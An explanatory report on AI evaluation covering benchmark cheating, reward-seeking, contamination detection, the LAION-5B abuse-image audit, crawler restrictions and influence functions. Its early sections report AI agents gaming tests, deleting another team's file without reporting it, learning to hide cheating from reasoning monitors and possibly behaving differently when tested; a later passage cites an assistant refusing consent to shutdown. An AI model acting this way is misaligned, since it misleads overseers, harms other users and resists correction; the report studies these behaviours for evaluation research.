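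AISI measured attempts to cheat, and its staff read the records to keep successful cheating out of its published scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gives a sense of how much cheating can inflate scores without such a check. It describes 22 models attempting 23 hacking tasks, with a separate audit of each attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were invalid. Cheating raised some individual scores up to fivefold. Earlier audits found much lower rates of cheating, such as the 0.3% of records that the US standards agency NIST flagged on a similar test.

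Loopholes affect rankings as well as scores. NIST (2025) notes that they effectively penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. Suppose one model solves 30% of tasks honestly, while another solves 25% honestly and passes a further 10% by cheating. The second model ranks higher, with 35%. Unlike the hard photographs in ImageNetV2, a loophole does not affect all models alike, so Hardt's defence of rankings does not apply.

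### The December 2026 tracker

The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks. Its benchmark, published in December 2026 as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report this.

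The tracker and Faisal's report give these rates, among others:

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
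| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from the same company cheat at very different rates, which supports AISI's view that details of training matter more than general ability. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least, so developers can apparently reduce cheating. These rates are not directly comparable with AISI's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

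The figures are uncertain because there are only 25 scenarios. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly chance, but the gap to Grok 4.7 could not. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a scenario is fair. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for its public ones itself. The score also gives equal weight to trivial and destructive shortcuts, and a low rate in tests may not hold in real use if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

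### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. It can also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because stray text in the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

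The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted a measure that did not depend on what models write in their reasoning. They wrote artificial news articles, papers and textbook passages, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on them. The documents for one copy implied that graders reward a certain compact way of writing Python code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the team calculated:

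grader gap = (share of compact code when the grader prefers it) − (share of compact code when the other authority prefers it)

If the copies used compact code in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap would be 50 points. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Opposing the two preferences matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might use compact code because it assumed the user wanted it too, or because the documents had mentioned it so often.

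Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The model's beliefs about graders also came to have more effect on its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed that tool to finish the task. Late in training, keeping the promise depended much more than before on whether the model believed that graders reward honesty or finished tasks.

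To check the measure, the team used a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its gap on compact code was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model, built on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to reward-hack less thoroughly.

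The o3 run had no safety training, so we cannot infer from the results how strongly the grader's preferences influenced the o3 that the public used. The fine-tuning could also make graders more prominent in a model's behaviour, although this should affect early and late stages alike. The study is better evidence for the trend than for the size of the effect in any released model. If the trend is general, good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because models that show the trend behave well partly to satisfy the grader.

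### Attempts to stop it

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis tested three prompts: an ordinary one, one that asked for a legitimate solution, and a stricter one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest. Even with the strictest prompt, eight of the 22 models passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a warning increased cheating. The methods of cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system.

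Closing the loopholes deals with the cause more directly. In the simple model above, it lowers h, the chance that a shortcut earns the reward. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed past incidents and sorted the weaknesses of agent benchmarks into eight recurring kinds, which they turned into a checklist for designers. They found that leading models cheat even on benchmarks they have not overfitted to, so a new, uncontaminated test can still be gamed. But a checklist of past faults cannot include shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and a more capable model may find some.

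A developer can also penalise shortcuts during training, but has to choose carefully what to penalise. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks, and the model learned to cheat without revealing that intention.

If a shortcut earns a reward of 1 and mentioning it in the reasoning carries a penalty of 0.5, a model that takes the shortcut silently gets 1, while one that mentions it gets 0.5. Training then favours silence, so anyone who monitors the reasoning sees more improvement than there has been. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

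## Can an outsider tell whether a model has seen a test?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model was trained on a particular test file, especially if the training data contained many exact copies. It is much harder to show that a model has not seen a test. An evaluator can look for cheating during a test in the record of what the model did, but contamination happens during training, which outsiders do not see, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

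### What the tester needs

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions, but few developers publish that data. Many search it themselves and report the result. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that readers then have to trust the developer, whose filters may contain bugs or cover only some benchmarks. Searches can also raise false alarms. For example, the reading test SQuAD quotes Wikipedia, so a search will find matches in any dataset that includes Wikipedia.

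Other methods need only the model's answers. One hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. The exact wording of a wrong option does not follow from the question, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen it before. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three models guessed hidden options correctly much less often in newly written questions than in existing benchmarks. They still got a few of the new ones right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove memorisation.

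*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods. A tester can ask a model to pick the original question from a list that also contains reworded copies, or check whether its answers are unusually uniform. The tester can also give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it continues word for word, much as OpenAI extracted solutions to coding tasks from three companies' models. Such tests can miss contamination, and later training can hide it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a finding that a short stage of reinforcement learning hid contamination introduced by earlier fine-tuning.

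A model can give a text an unusually high probability long before it can recite the text, so methods that use these probabilities are more sensitive than those that ask for recitation. An ordinary chat window does not show the probabilities, so testers usually need the model's weights or a programming interface that reports them.

### Testing one item at a time

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. The simplest version checks whether the model gives the item a high probability. But models also give high probabilities to simple or common text that wasn't in their training data. Researchers have tried to correct for this, for example by looking only at the least probable words or by comparing the item's probability with how well ordinary software compresses the text.

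Researchers measure how well a method detects training data by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen training item a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Some early studies reported about 0.8, but Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the methods barely beat guessing in most settings. They gave two main reasons: models are trained on most texts only once or a few times among a vast number of others, and many "unseen" texts closely resemble training texts.

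The early successes came largely from flawed comparisons. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the seen texts and articles from 2023 or later as the unseen ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that only counted words and had no access to the language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, far better than any of the membership inference methods. Those methods may have been detecting the age of the text rather than whether the model had seen it.

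Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using open models whose developers had published the shuffled order of the training data. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training and compared the texts it had already been trained on with those that came later in the order. Six methods tested on five models had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

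A method that takes much more computation works to some extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each text, they compared the model under test with reference models trained on the text and others trained without it. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained on each text once. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the team used half as much text and trained on it twice. An outsider could hardly use this method on a large commercial model, since it requires training many similar models on similar data.

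### Pooling weak signals

A difference too small to identify a single item can become visible when averaged over a whole benchmark. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) give a rough formula for how many items a tester needs:

number of items ≈ [2.49 ÷ (α × e)]²

A test for contamination needs many more items when the model has seen only part of the benchmark. If the model scores an average of 0.2 standard deviations higher on seen items than on unseen ones, and it has seen the whole benchmark, about 155 items give the tester an 80% chance of detecting contamination with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it has seen only a fifth of the benchmark, the tester needs about 3,900 items. GPQA Diamond has 198.

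Even this is optimistic, because in nine experiments where the formula recommended small samples, the actual chance of detection was between 1% and 74%. A report of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little unless the tester also states how much contamination the test could have detected.

The value of e also depends on what the model saw. Shihab and colleagues further trained a small model on data that included four copies of each of 200 test items. Exact copies raised the average score by about 1.0 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.7, and items with scrambled word order by 0.4. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect. Yet contamination that is harder to detect can help a model just as much. On the MuSR mysteries, for example, Olmo 3 gained about as much from reworded versions as from exact copies.

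Pooling also requires data to compare the benchmark with. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines several membership scores and tests whether they are higher for the suspect data than for similar data that the model cannot have seen. If the two sets differ in any other way, the test may detect that difference instead. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), the test wrongly flagged blog posts as training data because they differed from the posts used for comparison.

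### The order test

Oren and colleagues found a way to tell whether a model has seen a test without using a comparison set. Researchers usually publish a benchmark as a file of questions, often in an arbitrary order. A model trained on the file can learn that order, while a model that has never seen the file should not assign it a higher probability than other orders.

The tester joins the questions into one long text and records the probability that the model gives it. The tester then does the same for m shuffled versions and calculates:

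p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) ÷ (m + 1)

If 3 of 99 shuffles score at least as high as the published order, p is 4 ÷ 100, or 0.04. If none do, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 shuffles. When the order is arbitrary, a model that has not seen the file will get a p of 0.01 at most 1% of the time, so the tester knows the risk of a false accusation in advance.

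A lower p requires more shuffles, and the model has to process the whole benchmark for each one. Oren and colleagues therefore devised a faster version. It divides the file into groups of neighbouring questions and, within each group, compares the score of the published order with the average score of several shuffles. A standard statistical test then checks whether the published order scores higher on average across the groups. This version can produce extremely low p-values with only a few dozen shuffles per group.

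To check the method, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The order test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times. In another experiment, it began to detect some sets at two copies and became more reliable at about four.

The team then tested several public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. Oren and colleagues treat this result as borderline because running many tests makes a low p-value more likely to appear by chance.

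The order test can detect only the file as published. It would probably miss questions that a crawler had collected one by one from forums, and it cannot rule out paraphrases. It also gives false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary, so the team recommends that benchmark makers shuffle their questions before release and say so.

### When the order has a meaning

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, by Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), shows how this can mislead. The team ran the order test on four models that answer questions about images, using three medical benchmarks. Two of the 12 model-benchmark pairs had p-values below 0.01: Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE (medical scans) and LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA (pathology images).

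The team then tested BLIP-2, an older general model with no known training on medical questions. Its p-value on PathVQA was 0.0016, slightly lower than LLaVA-OneVision's 0.0020. PathVQA's file groups questions by the slide they came from, so neighbouring questions have more in common than they would in a random order. This can produce a low p-value even for a model that has never seen the file. Xu and colleagues therefore attributed the PathVQA result to the benchmark itself.

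The SLAKE result held up under the same check. Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005, while BLIP-2 and another general model had p-values of 0.31 and 0.97. The team ran 27 tests, and multiplying Qwen2.5-VL's p-value by 27 to correct for this gives 0.0135, which is still fairly strong evidence that the model was trained on the file.

On a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, the test flagged all five models in an extended group, while BLIP-2 had a p of 1.000. Xu and colleagues took this as no sign that BLIP-2 had seen the benchmark and as strong evidence that the others had. However, a p of 1.000 is suspicious too, because if the order were arbitrary, p would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a value this close to 1 would be as rare as one equally close to 0. Practically every shuffle scored higher than the published order, so the order probably has some meaning here as well, which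 weakens the evidence against the other five models. The public copy of OmniMedVQA also labels all its questions as training data, so a developer could have trained on them in good faith.

The audit also shows that a search for matching images can produce false matches. Software compared the benchmark pictures with 1.85 million figures from medical papers and flagged 20 pictures in SLAKE, about a fifth of the total. The researchers checked these and found at most one true copy. The others showed the same view of the body in different patients.

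### The reliability study

Researchers usually introduce a detection method with experiments in which it works well. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods under more realistic conditions for *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. They used 25 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, whose training data was known well enough to check the verdicts. Only 201 of 335 verdicts, or 60%, were correct. Adding up the results of the separate experiments gives these totals:

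| Method | What it compares | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Suspect items with similar unseen items | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Suspect items with machine-written imitations | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without an example from the same dataset | 71 of 144 (49%) |

LLM Dataset Inference did best when the comparison data was a good match. On samples from the Pile, a large public training dataset, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. In all four errors, it failed to identify training text from Common Crawl.

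LLM Dataset Inference did worse on real benchmarks, where the team used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen set to compare with its practice questions. It wrongly flagged three versions of the open model OLMo 2 as trained on the practice questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, probably because practice and test questions differ in difficulty or style. In this experiment it was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15. On medical models it made the opposite mistake, failing to detect that all seven had trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

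Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to solve the comparison problem by training a small model, the generator, to imitate the suspect data. It then checks whether real text is easier to tell from imitations with the audited model's probabilities than from the text alone. Benchmarks are too small for this method. With 2,000 documents per dataset, the imitations were so poor that a classifier could easily recognise them without the audited model, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With a generator trained on nearly all of each dataset, 23 of 32 were correct.

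*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) describes CoDeC, a method for checking whether a model has trained on a dataset. CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset before each test item and measures whether the model becomes more or less confident about the test item's text. With unfamiliar data, the added example usually raises confidence by showing the format and style. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. The score is the share of items for which confidence falls, and a score above 80% is a warning sign that the model has seen the dataset.

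In tests by its developers, Zawalski and colleagues, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%. Those tests compared different datasets, whereas Zarzecki and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish the training and held-out parts of the same dataset. On the Pile, it flagged all 16 training samples and all 16 held-out ones. The distinction matters because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's practice questions but not on its test questions. Zawalski and colleagues had warned that training on similar material can also produce a high score, so a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data.

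The study used mostly default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. But an outsider auditing a closed model doesn't know what it was trained on, so they can't check whether tuning helps. When Zarzecki and colleagues applied LLM Dataset Inference to models with undisclosed training data, it flagged every model family except Google's Gemma 3 as having trained on the practice questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. They inferred that Gemma 3 had probably not trained on those questions, but this inference is weak given the method's failures on MedQA.

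### Spiking the training data

Developers can make contamination easier to measure by preparing for it. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that they add some test items to the training data on purpose, chosen at random and in known numbers. Comparing these with items known to be absent shows how much the model's probabilities rise for text it has seen. The developer can then estimate the chance that the model saw any other test item, and give less weight to items it probably saw:

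corrected score = Σ [(1 − c) × y] ÷ Σ (1 − c)

For each question, c is the estimated chance that the model saw it, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 30 with a c of 0.9 and 70 with a c of 0.1. If the model gets 27 of the 30 and 42 of the 70 right, its raw score is 69%. The corrected score weights each question by 1 − c, which gives (2.7 + 37.8) ÷ (3 + 63), or about 61%.

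The team tested this with pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included test items, so it knew the true score. In one experiment, 30% of the MMLU questions had appeared 64 or 256 times in the training data. The typical error was 13.1 percentage points without correction and 6.4 with this kind of weighting. It fell to 1.8 when the team also used another model's answers to predict how the contaminated model would have done on questions it had probably seen.

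Corrections work less well when the leaked questions are unusually hard, because the remaining questions are then too easy to represent the whole test. In that case the combined method was still off by 15.4 points, compared with 29.2 without correction. For questions that had appeared only once, it was slightly worse than no correction, but both errors were small.

About ten spiked items were enough for the simple weighting. Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as test questions, so developers would not have to give up many questions. However, the experiments covered only exact copies. Readers would also have to trust the developer's account of what it added, though an outside body could reduce that reliance by choosing the items and keeping its own list.

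### Marker strings

Benchmark makers can also prepare for leaks by putting a long random code in their files, as was done for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Developers can search for the code and delete any document that contains it. Testers can also check whether a model gives the code a higher probability than other random codes of the same length (tianpan.co, 2026). It should do so only if the code, or something derived from it, was in the training data.

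A marker string mostly detects accidental contamination. A developer who wants to hide contamination can delete the string and keep the questions, and people who copy the questions to another site may leave the string out. Finding no trace of the string is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the test.

*DyePack* instead puts the markers among the questions, as extra items whose expected answers the makers have chosen at random. A model that gives those answers has probably trained on the file. The makers can calculate the risk of a false accusation. For example, with six independent markers and ten possible answers for each, a model that has never seen the file has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching all six. Testers need only the model's answers, but the makers must add the markers before publication, so the method doesn't work for existing benchmarks.

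### Private and new tests

Another approach is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data withheld from developers. The programme starts with vision-language models in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

Readers of a private test's results have to trust its operator to write good questions and grade them correctly. NIST suggests that evaluators compromise by publishing a representative sample of the tasks and holding back the rest. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also receives the questions, as happens on Chatbot Arena. Unless the operator can prevent this, the validity of a second run of the same test depends on the developer not having kept or used them.

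New questions avoid this problem for a while. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about something that happened after its training data ends. But readers have to trust the developer's stated cut-off date, including for any later training. If the tester compares scores on old and new questions, readers also have to trust that both sets are equally hard. Writing new questions repeatedly is expensive, and changing the questions makes it harder to compare models over time.

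Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing each question only as the internal numbers a model computes when reading it. A model could continue from these numbers and answer, but a developer would not have the text needed for ordinary training. The numbers would have to be translated for each type of model without changing the difficulty of the questions. The researchers rely on related work for this step and do not demonstrate it on a working benchmark.

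### Disclosure by the developer

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is still the most reliable basis for claims that a benchmark is clean, with statistical tests as supporting evidence. But if a developer only states that it removed a benchmark, readers have to trust its honesty, its software and its list of what to remove. The developers of Soofi S believed they had used only practice questions, and learned otherwise because they had published the dataset and other people read it.

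## What can an inspection of the training data find?

An inspection of training data can find specific items, such as illegal images or leaked test questions, and estimate how common a kind of content is. It is much worse at showing how that content affects a model. LAION-5B, a list of image links and captions published by the non-profit LAION, is a useful case because anyone could download it and several groups did.

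### Finding illegal images without viewing them

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Most US institutions, including Stanford, cannot legally view such images, even for research, so Thiel relied mainly on hashes, or file fingerprints. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a program can check a picture against the lists without showing it to anyone. A cryptographic hash matches only identical files. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches copies that someone has resized or compressed.

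404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) describes how Thiel took links that LAION's own safety classifier had marked as unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such images, then checked the matches. A search for similar pictures found more candidates for outside checking. Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the images came from many kinds of sites, including mainstream social media.

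The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) says the study covered more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset. These were the entries most likely to be unsafe, so one cannot scale up the count to the whole dataset or assume that the rest is clean. Thiel's paper calls the count a significant undercount because hash lists are incomplete, many links were dead, and the safety classifier makes mistakes.

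An open dataset also lets outsiders report problems, but someone has to act on the reports. In August 2022, a user told Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset, about an entry whose caption suggested child abuse. A LAION engineer removed the entry seven months later, by which time its link was dead.

### Cleaning the list

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets contain links to images, not the images themselves. This did not help people who had already downloaded the images. LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, and could have acted sooner if the researchers had told it first.

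For the cleaned version of August 2024, LAION obtained about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and another 3,114 from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against the poisoning attacks that Carlini and colleagues had described. This let it find matches without opening any links.

The search matched 2,236 entries, including the 1,008 that outsiders had already confirmed. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. The bound is correct for images on the organisations' lists in July 2024, but the search could not find images that nobody had reported. LAION also used cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies. Thiel's "undercount" and LAION's "upper bound" are compatible because Thiel meant all the illegal material in the dataset and LAION meant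 only known files.

Publishing a cleaned list creates a risk, because anyone with the old list can compare the two and see what was removed. LAION removed about 65 million entries in all, mostly because its safety classifier and keyword filters flagged them, so the 2,236 links are hidden among millions of others. People with old copies can also use the comparison to clean them.

The cleaning did not change models already trained on the old list, including versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and several CLIP models. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Stanford had recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Copies that people had already downloaded still work. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from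 AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praises LAION's improvements but says the next step is to withdraw the "tainted models".

The audit also could not establish how much the illegal images had affected those models, because an image generator can combine ideas it learned from separate, legal pictures. Thiel writes that the illegal images probably had some influence, especially the repeated ones, but that their presence does not prove that the influence was drastic. Measuring the effect would require training a second model without them, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with sketches. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had trained its own models on a filtered part of the dataset.

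### Hateful captions in a growing dataset

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined captions instead of pictures. They compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, which has about 2 billion pairs, to find out whether the larger dataset contained a higher share of hateful text. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A classifier scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language, and the team calculated:

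hate content rate = 100 × (captions with any score above 0.5) ÷ (captions checked)

The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger dataset, a rise of about 15%. The paper reports a more cautious 12% because it compares the top of the first estimate's uncertainty range with the bottom of the second's. At the higher rate, the English part of LAION-5B would contain about 8 million such captions.

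Sampling error cannot explain the difference, but dataset size may not be the cause either. LAION had also relaxed its CLIP filter, lowering the minimum match score between picture and caption from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues suggest that this change or a greater reliance on low-quality parts of Common Crawl may explain the difference. Comparing two datasets that differ in several ways cannot separate these causes.

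The study also found that checking pictures does not remove hateful text. Among pictures that LAION's safety classifier rated acceptable, 0.24% had captions that scored as hateful, and some of the worst captions accompanied inoffensive pictures.

All these figures depend on a single classifier. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to one caption, a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would class as political opinion. The team recommends repeating the analysis with other classifiers. Even with open data, limited computing power meant the team could check less than 1% of either dataset.

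### What site owners allow

An inspection can also examine the websites that a dataset came from. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) of the Data Provenance Initiative studied about 14,000 web domains behind three text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the largest sources in each dataset and a random sample of 10,000 others. They then used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track how each site's robots.txt file and terms of service changed between January 2016 and April 2024.

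Restrictions rose sharply after OpenAI and Google announced in 2023 how site owners could block their AI crawlers:

| Share of tokens from sites that fully blocked at least one tracked crawler | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | About 1% | 5% to 7% |
| Largest sources | Under 3% | 20% to 33% |

A site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one company, so any single developer may have lost less than this. Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI accounted for 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. A site owner who wants to keep out every AI developer has to know the name of each crawler, which favours lesser-known companies.

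Terms of service are stricter than robots.txt files. They restricted the use of 45% to 55% of tokens in the three datasets, including some from sites whose robots.txt file allowed crawling. Most crawlers ignore these terms, and compliance with robots.txt is voluntary.

Old datasets keep pages that their owners later restrict. C4 comes from a crawl made in April 2019, so it still contains articles from newspapers that have since blocked crawlers. Few owners could have had AI training in mind in 2019, so the lack of a restriction then does not show that they agreed to it, and Longpre and colleagues do not claim that it does.

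News sites have been among the quickest to restrict crawling. In the sample of largest sources, full blocks covered nearly 45% of news tokens in April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. New crawls that obey these blocks could therefore contain a higher share of unreliable news, although developers can filter it out or buy licences from publishers.

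### Tracing an answer to matching text

An audit can also start with something a model has written, rather than with the data, and look for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open OLMo models. The tool searches all their training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

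The search is fast because the team sorted the data in advance. The sorted list has an entry for every position in the training text, arranged alphabetically by the words that follow. To look up a phrase, a program checks the middle of the list, decides which half the phrase belongs in and repeats the process on that half. Searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps. If the whole phrase does not occur in the data, the nearest entry shows how much of it does.

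From each starting point in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage that matches text in the training data. It keeps the passages with the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each passage, it retrieves up to 10 documents and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary resembles the whole conversation. In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool showed web pages with the same words. The user could then judge whether the pages were trustworthy.

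Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, and many other pages may state the fact differently. The tool also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupted the match.

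### Estimating which examples mattered

To find out whether a training example caused an answer, one could remove it, train the model again and compare the results. This is far too expensive to do for every example, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

L(test) is the model's loss on the answer under study, and L(train) is its loss on one training example. ∇ is the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying the training gradient by −H⁻¹ estimates how the weights would change if the example counted for more. Multiplying the result by the test gradient estimates how the loss on the answer would then change. The raised T means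 that the first list is turned on its side so that the product is a single number.

In a hypothetical model with one weight, if the test gradient is 3, the training gradient is 2 and H is 4, the influence is −(3 × 2) ÷ 4 = −1.5. The negative sign means the training example makes the answer more likely. If the training data has 1,000 examples, adding a second copy of this one would lower the loss on the answer by about 1.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0015.

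H is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a model of this size. They treated its layers as independent, approximated each layer's part of H with much smaller tables, and left out the attention layers.

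This made H manageable, but the program still had to compute a gradient for every training example it considered. Doing so for the whole dataset would cost as much as the original training, which the team put at millions of dollars, and would have to be repeated for each new question. To reduce the cost, the team either used a keyword search to select 10,000 candidate passages, which misses influential passages that share few words with the question, or processed many questions together. In both cases it searched only a fraction of the data.

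In one conversation studied, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages merely shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a lonely ship's computer talks to a crew about to leave it, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. This suggests that larger models draw on more abstract similarities. The influence was also spread over many passages, so deleting a few would probably not have removed the behaviour.

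The mathematics assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which is not true of large neural networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their results as the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, which can differ from the effect of retraining it without the example.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right training examples. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that supported a particular fact or point of grammar. They looked at cases that only the models trained with those sentences got right, where the sentences had presumably made the difference. Influence functions should have ranked those sentences near the top.

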